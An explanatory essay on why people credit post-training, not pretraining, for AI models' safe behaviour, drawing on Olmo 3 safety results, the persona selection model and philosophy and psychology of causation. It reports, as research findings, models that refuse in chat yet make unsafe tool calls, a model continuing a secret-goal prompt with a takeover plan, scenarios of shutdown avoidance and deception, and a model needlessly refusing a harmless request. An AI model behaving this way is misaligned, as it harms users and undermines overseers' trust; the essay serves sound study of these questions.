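# Mistaking background conditions for causes when explaining why AI systems behave well

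## How an AI assistant is trained, and what a background condition is

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Developers train it in several stages. When the finished model refuses dangerous requests or tells the truth, people tend to credit one of those stages, typically by saying something like "fine-tuning made this model safe". Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, but in such sentences it usually refers loosely to post-training, which is all the training after the first, very large round. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, makes a strong version of the claim. It says that models fresh from the first round often reproduce misinformation and toxicity from their data, and that post-training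 "solves both problems".

Post-training can make a model's answers much safer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In one test, the model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests before post-training and 3.9% afterwards. Crediting post-training for this drop doesn't identify which part of it was responsible, or which existing features of the model it depended on. The drop also doesn't show that the model is safe in general, because a model that declines harmful requests in conversation is often unsafe in other ways.

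### From architecture to assistant

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its maker, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage.

Developers choose a network's architecture before they train it. The architecture determines how many layers the network has and how information passes between them. Most assistants use a transformer, whose attention layers let the network draw on any earlier part of the text when it predicts the next token. Developers can change the architecture too, although it can look like the one fixed part of the process. In March 2026 the institute, known as Ai2, released Olmo Hybrid, which combines attention with recurrent layers that carry a running summary of the text forward. An untrained network of either design produces gibberish.

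Pretraining is the first and largest stage. At each position in a huge corpus, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. (Formally, it minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token.) Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The network learns facts, grammar and arithmetic because they help with prediction. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, add that good prediction also requires a model of how different people and characters think and behave.

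Midtraining comes late in the same process and uses a smaller, selected dataset. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The developers included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. After a short stage that extended the model to long documents, they had a base model, meaning a language model that has finished pretraining and has had no post-training. This base model had already been trained on text much like an assistant's work.

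Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers supply conversations that contain good replies, and the model learns to predict those replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict which reply people would prefer, then adjust the assistant to make replies that the reward model scores highly more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

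Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. A scorer grades them, and training makes answers like the higher-graded ones more likely. The scorer can be a model of human preferences, but *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a now common alternative, "verifiable rewards", in which simple rules check an answer against a reference. Olmo 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

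*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this last stage, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs. If the model never refused a request after the earlier stages, the scorer would have no refusal to reward.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. A short stage can make a very large difference to how a model behaves, so these times don't show how much credit each stage deserves.

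### What a base model does when someone treats it as an assistant

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are an ordinary kind of document. Users have long worked around this by formatting the input as a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant", sometimes after some sample exchanges (one early prompt contained fourteen), and letting the model write the Assistant's next turn. The most likely continuation is then a helpful reply. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe the result as a rudimentary assistant. They hold that post-training "elicits and refines" a character the model could already play.

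A base model has measurable tendencies of its own, which vary with its pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares an ordinary base model with two others whose pretraining included regular reflection on safety, all before any fine-tuning. Attacks designed to draw out harmful text succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary model, and 2.92% and 1.01% against the other two.

Other tendencies do seem to arrive later. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used a coin flip to look for one. A user's message says that heads will lead to a harmless task and tails to a harmful one (or the reverse), and stops just before the result. Base models give heads and tails roughly equal probability, while most of the post-trained models give extra probability to whichever side leads to the harmless task.

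Olmo comes in two main post-trained versions, Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. The lean appeared at the DPO stage in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model. It never appeared in the Think model, which went through the same sequence of stages. The Instruct preference pairs ranked chat replies, while the Think pairs ranked the quality of reasoning, so the content of the data seems to explain the lean better than the use of DPO does.

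### What "behaves well" means as a measurement

To explain good behaviour, we have to measure it by counting how often a model does a specified thing on a specified set of prompts, according to a specified judge. Latif and colleagues used 436 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test and 1,200 from the AILuminate test. A second language model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage. Both versions start from the same base model.

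| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| After DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

"Fine-tuning" here consists of three stages. SFT produced nearly all of the improvement, but DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions. The small differences are uncertain because two runs of the same Instruct model after SFT gave 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench. That model's first and last post-training figures on the test are therefore hard to tell apart. Part of the large drop may also come from a difference in format, since the base model received its requests as raw text and the later versions received theirs in a chat format.

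The scores also depend on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which scores how far a model fulfils a request, gave the base model 55.4% and the finished Instruct model 24.1%. The Instruct model still scores lower, but 24.1% is much less reassuring than 3.9%.

Counting unsafe answers in conversation measures only one part of good behavior. Measuring truthfulness requires asking questions with known answers and counting the false statements, and a model could do well on either measure while doing badly on the other. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both and be useless. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a milder version of this problem, in which a model called SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because this was "not appropriate".

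The gap between what a model says and what it does is the one most likely to mislead people. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) presented harmful requests to five models, first as plain chat and then with software tools available, such as functions that change a student's grade or start a wire transfer. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. Under ordinary prompting with tools, they made an unsafe tool call in 10% to 52% of the cases they had refused. The prompts with tools also mentioned those tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the setting. Command R had the lowest rate, but this did not reflect restraint, since it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

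A model can even refuse in words and make the harmful tool call in the same reply. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls in its tests came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. Ignorance of the harm doesn't seem to explain this. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), models retain substantial information about harmfulness when tools are present, but that information leads to refusal less robustly.

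Another measure is the misalignment rate, which is based on choices in high-stakes scenarios. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which they counted as misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving an overseer. The rate is the share of cases in which a model picks the misaligned action. Choosing an action in a written scenario is different from carrying it out, so the rate is not a substitute for a test in which the model can use tools.

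### The match and the dry leaves

A background condition here is a factor that an outcome depends on but that people do not name as its cause. Suppose someone drops a lit match on a pile of dry leaves, and the leaves catch fire. The fire would not have started without the match, or if the leaves had been soaking wet. Yet nearly everyone would say that the match caused the fire, and would mention the dryness as a condition, if at all.

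An outcome depends counterfactually on a factor if the outcome would not have happened without the factor. When a behaviour is measured as a rate, it depends on a factor if the rate would have been different had the factor been absent or different. Let U(b, f) be the unsafe-answer rate of a model with base training b and post-training f. The rate depends on post-training if U(b, f) differs from U(b, f\*), where f\* is some alternative, such as no post-training at all. It depends on base training if U(b, f) differs from U(b\*, f), where b\* is some alternative base training. Both can be true of the same model. A factor is causally relevant to a behaviour when the behaviour depends on it in this way.

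Counterfactual dependence has a known gap as a test for causes. In the philosopher David Lewis's theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* sets out, it is enough for causation but not required. If two assassins shoot a president at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, the death does not depend on either shot alone. Similarly, SFT and preference training might each be enough to teach a model to refuse. A developer who removed one of them would then see no change, and might wrongly conclude that it could not produce refusals.

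The test also counts a great many things as causes. The president's death depends on his grandmother having had children, and an assistant's good manners depend on the electricity supply. People have to select from among these causes, and doing so is not in itself an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) explains that "the cause" means something like the most salient cause in the context. A speaker can also select several causes at once. If four movers carry a piano upstairs, each mover's effort is a cause, and the staircase is a condition. Philosophers disagree about whether the choice has any deeper basis, but a person who blames the match for a fire has said something true and useful.

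### Where the choice goes wrong

People go wrong when they call one condition the cause and conclude that the others did not matter. "The match caused the fire" does not imply that the dryness was irrelevant, and "post-training made the model safe" does not imply that pretraining was irrelevant. Tice and colleagues gave the same post-training (SFT and DPO) to models with different pretraining. One had been pretrained on ordinary web text, and another on web text plus documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up roughly 1% of the total. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first had a misalignment rate of 34% after post-training and the second 9%. Crediting the post-training while denying that pretraining mattered would be a factual mistake about these models.

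Another mistake is to explain a difference between two cases by a factor they share. Suppose two piles of leaves are equally dry, and someone drops a match on only one. That pile would not have burned if it had been wet, but dryness cannot explain why it burned and the other didn't. Similarly, the finished Instruct version of Olmo 3 gave fewer unsafe answers than the finished Think version on both tests in the table. It would be a mistake to credit pretraining for this difference, because the two versions share a base model. The difference has to come from post-training or from the way the two versions run.

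A person can be right that a match started a fire and still wrongly expect another match to start one in the rain. *Before Retrieval Begins* includes a small experiment that shows how this mistake happens with fine-tuning. Its training set contained 80 harmful requests paired with plain refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none with tool calls. In three cases, the training also reduced harmful tool calls and left the tested harmless behaviour intact. On other models, the same training caused problems. Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat tool-call tokens, while Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using their tools even for harmless requests. This was a pilot with a single random seed, so these failures may not recur, but a developer who had seen only the successes would have had good reason to expect the same training to work on the next model.

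## State which behaviour is explained, and compared with what

The question "Why does this model refuse?" is incomplete without the exact behaviour to be explained and a comparison case in which the outcome would have been different. The right answer depends on both. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over how people pick one cause from many, and much of that argument is about what a complete question has to contain.

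### Whole causes and chosen ones

John Stuart Mill thought the choice of one condition as the cause had no scientific basis. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, he imagines a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People say that the dish killed him, but his death also depended on his constitution, his state of health and perhaps even the weather. Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have "no right" to call one member of it the cause. Similarly, we can correctly say that a stone sinks in water because the earth attracts it, or because it is denser than water. Which we say depends on the purpose of the conversation, so Mill called the selection "capricious".

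By this standard, "post-training made the model safe" and "pretraining made the model safe" are both shorthand. The full cause of a refusal includes the architecture, pretraining, post-training and the prompt. It also includes the absence of anything that would have prevented the refusal, such as a prompt designed to get round the training.

David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory of causation starts from dependence, also declined to explain the choice. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* quotes a 1973 passage in which he wrote that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". He was asking what makes something one of the causes, which he regarded as a prior question. The paper also discusses a well-known example in which lightning starts a forest fire while scientists watch through a telescope from Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen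 is rare. Forest rangers on Earth would name the lightning as the cause and the Venusians would presumably name the oxygen, but they need not disagree about anything that happened in the forest.

Courts have to decide which of several necessary factors counts as the cause. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to state the rules that judges and everyone else already follow. According to Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, their rules say that a necessary factor is a cause if it is either a voluntary human act or a condition that is abnormal in the circumstances, and no later act or freak event breaks the connection. An arsonist's act causes a house fire, and the oxygen is a mere condition. If one person drops a cigarette in the bracken and another pours petrol on the dying flames, the second person caused the forest fire.

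Hart and Honoré accepted that people differ over what is abnormal. For example, an Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while the World Food Authority blames the government for keeping no reserves. Lipton argues that abnormality doesn't explain why they blame different things, since the drought would still help to explain the famine if droughts were common. The peasant and the officials have different comparisons in mind. The peasant wants to know why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the officials want to know why it struck India and not countries that had reserves.

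J. L. Mackie was more exact about what kind of condition people call a cause. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, rejected the tempting idea that a cause must be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. It is more often an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Suppose that leaves burn exactly when

(A and X) or Y

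is true, where A is a dropped match, X is everything else the match needs, and Y is every other way to start the fire. The match isn't enough alone, X isn't enough without it, and lightning could have done the job instead. For a refusal, A might be training on sample refusals, X a base model that can tell which requests are harmful, and Y a long prompt that gets the same result. But the ability to recognise harm is an INUS condition too, so the formula doesn't favour the training over the ability.

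A legal variant of this idea addresses the gap in the dependence test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the "NESS" test, which a factor passes if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. When two assassins fire fatal shots at the same moment, each shot passes. So would each of two training stages if either alone could teach a model to refuse.

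Mackie added a causal field to separate causes from conditions. *INUS Analysis of Causation* describes this field as "the region that is to be divided by the cause". If the field is people in general, the virus is a good answer to the question of what causes influenza. But if the field contains only people who have been near the virus, they all share that exposure, so the answer has to be something else, such as weak immunity.

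### Fixing the comparison

Germund Hesslow suggested in 1988 that which cause we select depends on what we compare the case with. C. K. Waters later proposed that biologists look for "actual difference-makers", the factors that really vary in a population and account for its differences. Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* illustrates Waters's idea with a red-eyed fruit fly. Among flies that differ from it only in one gene, some of which have purple eyes, the gene is the difference-maker. If the same fly, with the same history, is instead placed among genetically identical flies raised at different temperatures, and temperature affects eye colour, then temperature is the difference-maker.

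People's interests determine which causal question they ask, but the facts determine the answer. In Lipton's example, a house has sickly plants at the front and thriving ones at the back. If the soil is the same on both sides, it can't explain the contrast, however interested in soil the gardener is. If only the back gets steady light, the light can explain it.

Fixing the comparison rules out everything the two cases share, though more than one explanation may remain, since the plants at the back might also get more water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a form for causal claims, defended by Jonathan Schaffer, that states a comparison for both the cause and the effect: "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*". A claim in this form about Olmo 3 would be that supervised fine-tuning, rather than no post-training, caused a low rate of unsafe answers rather than a high one.

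Franklin-Hall thinks comparisons can't fully explain why people cite some causes and ignore others. People explain a broken window by the thrown brick and ignore the absence of a wall in front of the glass, apparently without comparing the window with anything. A theory based on comparisons could be made to fit any answer if philosophers could always say that the comparison was implicit.

She proposes that a good explanation provides a lot of stability with little detail. She measures detail by how many ways the world might be that the explanation rules out, and stability by counting the slightly altered versions of the past in which the event still happens. The "stability boost" is how much that count rises when the proposed cause is added wherever it was missing. A dropped cigarette gives a forest fire a large boost, because it could easily not have been dropped and the fire is very likely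 once it has been. Oxygen gives almost none, because it was going to be there anyway, but it would give a large boost in a factory designed to keep it out.

This explains some selections well. Biologists explain the sex of a turtle by the temperature of its egg and the sex of a mammal by its chromosomes, although genes and environment matter in both animals. But Franklin-Hall concedes that her principle doesn't always pick out a single cause. Suppose an angry driver speeds down a wet road and crashes. A police officer may cite the speed and a psychologist the anger, but the crash required a combination of unstable factors, and a complete explanation has to include them all. Which factor each person mentions depends on their practical interests.

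An assistant's good behaviour often seems more like the crash than the forest fire, because developers could easily have chosen either different pretraining data or different replies to reward. When the behaviour depends on both choices, Franklin-Hall's principle gives no reason to mention only the rewards.

### Fixing the behaviour

How the behaviour is described can also change the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a structure that collapsed because a bolt gave way so suddenly, not because it gave way. Similarly, "the model refused" and "the model refused curtly" are different things to explain. Training on the tone of replies might explain the curtness without affecting whether the model refuses.

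It also matters whether the question is about one reply or a general tendency. Lipton discusses a driver who speeds for a while, slows down, and later hits a lorry at a crossroads. Without the speeding, the driver would have arrived at a different moment and missed the lorry. But the speeding didn't make a collision at the crossroads any more likely, and Lipton says we wouldn't ordinarily call it a cause. The order of the training data could similarly affect a single reply without affecting the tendency. With another order, the model might have answered one particular harmful request that it in fact refused, even if its overall refusal rate would have been the same.

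### One model, three comparisons

Suppose model A clearly refuses 90% of the harmful requests in a test. The table compares it with four other systems, using invented figures. All five have the same architecture, and models A and B had the same post-training.

| System | Pretraining | Post-training | Clear refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Corpus 1 | Yes | 90% |
| A's base model | Corpus 1 | No | 50% |
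| Model B | Corpus 2 | Yes | 50% |
| B's base model | Corpus 2 | No | 10% |
| Untrained network | None | No | 0% |

Post-training explains why A refuses more often than its own base model, since the two share everything else. Marks and colleagues report a real comparison of this kind, using a coin-flip test that Nguyen later applied to other models. In one version, heads would lead to a question about dice and tails to a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, its base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability.

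When models A and B had the same post-training but different pretraining, the difference in pretraining explains why A refuses more often than B. In Tice and colleagues' models, for example, extra pretraining documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment rate while the post-training stayed the same. Marks and colleagues point out that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made the finished assistant behave worse. The comparison is more complicated when post-training includes reinforcement learning. Each model then trains on its own answers, so two models can go through the same procedure and still learn from different examples.

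If we ask why A refuses more often than an untrained network, the architecture can't explain the difference, because both networks share it. They differ in both pretraining and post-training, so this comparison shows the combined effect of training but not how much each stage contributed. To isolate the effect of pretraining, a developer would have to give the untrained network the same post-training as A.

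Such a network might still learn something. Marks and colleagues note that networks that started from random parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without any human games to copy. But even random moves produce some wins to learn from, whereas random tokens would almost never form a refusal. Supervised examples might teach the network some stock phrases, but it is unclear whether it would learn when to use them.

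The choice of measure also matters. The untrained network's gibberish contains no usable instructions for poisoning anyone. If the test counted unsafe answers instead of clear refusals, the network would score at least as well as A, and there would be no improvement for training to explain.

Post-training and pretraining are therefore both correct explanations of why A refuses so often, depending on what A is compared with. The figures in the table are the same for either comparison. Two people who name different stages may agree on all the facts, and they disagree about A only if they have the same comparison in mind.

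### What the persona selection model explains

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is an account of how pretraining and post-training work together. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues say the general idea is not original to them.

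The model can also be used to predict the effects of training. Training the Assistant on a reply to a given input should make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that input. A programmer who slips security flaws into code unasked is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code can make a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the same reply is consistent with being helpful, and training on it does not cause the broader bad behaviour.

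In a strict version of this view, training works much like updating beliefs on evidence. Let p(h) be the weight that the base model gives to character h. After training on the example, the new weight is proportional to

p(h) × P(y | x, h),

where the second term is the probability that character h would give reply y to input x. Suppose there are only two characters, one careful and one heedless. The careful one refuses every request in the test and the heedless one refuses none. Suppose also that the post-training examples, taken together, are nine times as probable coming from the careful character.

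A's base model gives the two characters equal weight. Post-training changes the odds in favour of the careful character from 1:1 to 9:1, so A refuses 90% of the time. B's base model starts with odds of 1:9, and the same post-training brings them only to 1:1, so B refuses 50% of the time. Pretraining supplies the starting weights, and post-training supplies the factor of nine. If the careful character had started with no weight, no amount of this kind of training would have helped. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows clearly what each stage contributes.

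Marks and colleagues use the persona selection model to explain why the Assistant resembles characters in the training data, when it could have been "learned from scratch" with behaviours unrelated to theirs. When they began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Pretraining explains well why these replies took human or story-like forms.

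On the persona selection model, the available characters come from the pretraining corpus, which also contains the Terminator and HAL 9000, and post-training does much to determine which character users meet. It therefore doesn't follow that pretraining makes assistants good. Anyone who cites the model to dismiss post-training has confused the source of the characters with the reason one of them was selected. The related "superficial alignment hypothesis", that fine-tuning mostly teaches a style of response, invites the same confusion.

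*From Tokens To Agents* states the opposing view most boldly, but it goes too far in claiming that post-training "solves" misinformation and toxicity, as the tests of finished models show. Marks and colleagues provide better evidence for post-training when they list observations that fit their own view poorly. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a heading about making anthrax and a first step, with no conversation around it, the model always changed the subject. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only in post-trained models, some of them connected with refusal.

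These findings are evidence that post-training does more than choose among ready-made characters. But they come from comparing finished models with base models, so they can't show that the same post-training would work as well on a different base model. On both views, post-training changes a model's behaviour, and the disagreement is over how much of the result it builds from nothing.

Marks and colleagues leave that question open. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another study, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. They expect much larger post-training runs to allow more new learning, although they didn't find that their model became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

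They are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a system does. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it works like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who therefore isn't lying. A test that counts only the denials would give both models the same score, so anyone explaining the model's "honesty" first has to decide whether they are explaining the denial or the reason for it.

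### Credit for a deliberate step

Hart and Honoré's rule about voluntary acts gives people another reason to name post-training. Dray (1986) explains in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* that people tracing causes tend to stop at such acts. Suppose a man who knows a hurricane is coming secretly weakens the supports of his neighbour's roof. When the roof falls in, people trace the collapse past the weak supports to the man, and they are reluctant to go further back.

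If we trace a refusal back in the same way, we soon reach someone at an AI company who chose examples of refusals because they wanted the model to refuse. Further back are the millions of people who wrote the pretraining text, nearly all with no thought of shaping an AI assistant. The company's deliberate choice is a natural place to stop. But the same rule can also lead us to stop at pretraining, as when Tice and colleagues deliberately added documents about well-behaved AI to their pretraining data for a similar purpose.

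The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on law separates the use of "cause" to explain an event from its use to assign responsibility. Dray doubts that Hart and Honoré had different rules for the two, and he shows that value judgments enter both. To call a government's failure to store food abnormal, we may need a view about what governments ought to do. But he also reports their argument that causing harm is only a reason for holding someone responsible. In their New York example, a person negligently starts a fire that destroys a row of neighbouring houses, but the law makes that person pay only for the first.

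Credit is just as poor a guide to the size of an effect. Mill considered a motion that an assembly passes on the chairman's casting vote. If the other votes were tied at 50 to 50, the motion needed all 51 of its supporters, and the chairman's vote added no more than any other vote in favour. We may still say that he caused the result, because we want to stress his personal responsibility.

In the invented table, removing A's post-training lowers the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, and so does replacing its pretraining corpus with B's. If the developer designed the post-training with great care and picked the corpus because it was cheap, the post-training would earn praise for that care, but the corpus would have made just as large a difference.

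Knowledge and intention can change how much credit someone deserves without changing the effect. Lipton compares two people who leave small fires burning before a storm, only one of whom has seen the forecast. We judge them differently, although the wind spreads both fires in the same way. Suppose two AI companies have identical pretraining data, including many documents about well-behaved AI. One wrote those documents to improve its model, while the other's web crawler happened to collect them. If the rest of the training is the same, the two models will behave alike, but only the first company deserves credit for planning that behaviour.

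## Ask why one factor stands out as the cause

Psychologists have found that when an outcome needs two things, people usually name the rarer one as the cause. If people credit fine-tuning for that reason, their choice isn't evidence that fine-tuning did more than pretraining.

### Factors that never vary

Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, propose that people look for causes within a limited set of cases, which they call a focal set. Within that set, people compare how often the effect occurs with and without a factor:

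Δp = P(effect, when the factor is present) − P(effect, when the factor is absent)

If Δp is noticeably above zero, people call the factor a cause. If a factor is present in every case in the set, people can't calculate Δp because they have no cases without it to compare. They then draw on other cases they know about. If the factor makes a difference in those cases, they call it an enabling condition, and if it makes no difference anywhere, they call it irrelevant. Plane crash investigators only consider flights that were subject to gravity, so they treat gravity as a condition, a broken component as the cause, and the colour of the seats as irrelevant.

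Cheng and Novick tested this idea in 1991 with two stories about plants. In one story, a farmer has five cornfields. The corn matures in the four fields with fresh soil but not in the fifth, where earlier farming has used up the nutrients. The fields do not differ in sunlight, water or whether a house stands next to the plants. Participants had to label each factor as a cause, an enabling condition, irrelevant or an inhibitor. As the theory predicted, they treated the nutrients as the cause, the sunlight and water as enabling conditions and the house as irrelevant. In the other story, about dandelions, the sunlight varied and the nutrients stayed the same. Participants then treated sunlight as the cause and nutrients as an enabling condition, although plants need both in either story.

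Each story also had a version in which the plants grew in only a few places, because the varying factor was rare. Cheng and Novick report that this had "absolutely no impact" on how people labelled the factors. People could still call a common factor the cause, as long as it was sometimes missing.

Someone who thinks only about assistants built on pretrained transformers has a focal set in which pretraining and architecture never vary. Post-training does vary, so it is the obvious candidate for the cause. They may call pretraining a mere condition only because of the models they had in mind. This is an inference, because the experiments did not involve AI training. Cheng and Novick's participants made judgments about plants, and the later experiments used pens and coloured balls.

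### Broken rules and rare events

In the best-known experiment on how people choose causes, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, while professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

Knobe and Fraser gave this story to 18 undergraduates in 2008. On average, the students agreed that the professor had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had, although the problem depended on both of them. That is a very small sample, but Bebb and Beebee list more than a dozen later studies that found the same effect, many using other stories. They call the effect one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy.

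People seem to single out the professor because of the rule against professors taking pens. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes another version in which professors may take pens too. People were then significantly less inclined to say the professor caused the problem, even though professors took pens in both versions. In a further experiment, the assistants never took pens despite having permission, and the professors always did despite the ban. People still tended to name the professor as the cause.

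Rules also affect which omissions people see as causes. In an example that Bebb and Beebee discuss, Jack promises to water his neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. The Queen could also have watered it, but only Jack's failure seems like a cause. People may judge harmful AI answers similarly. Suppose a model explains how to make a poison, and the developer could have prevented this by training the model to refuse or by removing the relevant chemistry from its corpus. If people expect developers to train models to refuse but don't expect them to remove the chemistry, they will probably blame the missing refusal training.

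Icard and colleagues tested whether rare events affect people's causal judgments as broken rules do, and whether it matters if an outcome needs both causes or only one. They ran two online experiments, each with 480 recruits and four stories. Each person read one version of one story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a particular person or event had caused the outcome. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the stories, in which a professor applies to two committees for new computers and both approve. Depending on the version, the budget committee approves almost all applications or almost none. Some participants read that the professor needed both approvals, and others that one was enough.

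Icard and colleagues excluded people who had misunderstood the stories, which left 426 participants in the experiment on rules and 370 in the one on rarity. The table gives the average ratings.

| What made the cause unusual | What the outcome needed | Rating when unusual | Rating when normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule | Both causes | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| It broke a rule | Either cause | 3.25 | 4.18 |
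| It was rare | Both causes | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| It was rare | Either cause | 3.89 | 4.67 |

People gave an unusual cause more credit when the outcome needed both causes, and less when either was enough. Blame for wrongdoing alone is hard to square with the lower ratings, because it ought to raise the rule-breaker's rating every time. Blame may still play some part, since breaking a rule raised the ratings less in the one story with a good outcome.

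How much people credit one cause can also depend on how unlikely the other was. In an earlier experiment that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins a game only if a coin lands heads and the total of two dice is high enough. The coin lands heads, Alex rolls a 12, and he wins. People gave the coin less credit when Alex had needed more than 11 than when he had needed more than 2, although the coin's chances were the same. The difference disappeared when either heads or a high enough total was sufficient to win.

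### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues explain these results with a measure of how strongly people will regard a factor, C, as the cause:

strength = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

We measure the necessity of C by removing C from what actually happened, leaving the other factor as it was, and asking how likely it is that the outcome would not occur. We measure its sufficiency by putting C in place, letting the other factor vary as it normally does, and asking how likely the outcome is.

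The idea behind the formula is that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and that normal alternatives come to mind more easily. When people imagine a case without C, they check whether C was necessary, and when they imagine a case with C, they check whether it would have been sufficient. When C is rare, people mostly imagine cases without it, so necessity counts for more. Icard and colleagues suggest that rules have a similar effect, because people are less likely to imagine someone breaking them. They didn't test directly whether people go through these steps.

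Suppose that C and another factor, A, both occurred. If the outcome needed both, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A), which gives

strength = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A).

If either factor alone was enough, C was not necessary, because A would have produced the outcome without it. C's sufficiency is 1, so its strength is P(C).

We can apply this to an AI model with some invented frequencies. Suppose that, of all the language models someone has in mind, 99% had pretraining on human text and 40% had safety tuning, meaning post-training on refusals. The person wants to explain why a model that had both refuses harmful requests. If refusal needs both, the scores are:

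- Safety tuning: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.996
- Pretraining: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.406

If either is enough, the order is reversed:

| Factor | Share of models | Strength if both are needed | Strength if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning | 40% | 0.996 | 0.40 |
| Pretraining on human text | 99% | 0.406 | 0.99 |

When refusal needs both pretraining and safety tuning, removing either one would end it, so the model depends on them equally. Safety tuning scores 0.996 and pretraining 0.406 only because safety tuning is rarer among other models. Rarity alone can therefore determine which factor people name as the cause. If every developer adopted safety tuning, its score would fall to 0.99 and the score for pretraining would rise to 1, putting pretraining slightly ahead even though the model had not changed.

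The order can also depend on how narrowly someone describes a factor. Almost every language model learns from human text, but far fewer learn from documents written to show AI systems behaving well. Suppose 5% of models were pretrained on such documents, 40% had safety tuning, and some good behaviour needed both. The documents would score 0.97 and the tuning 0.62.

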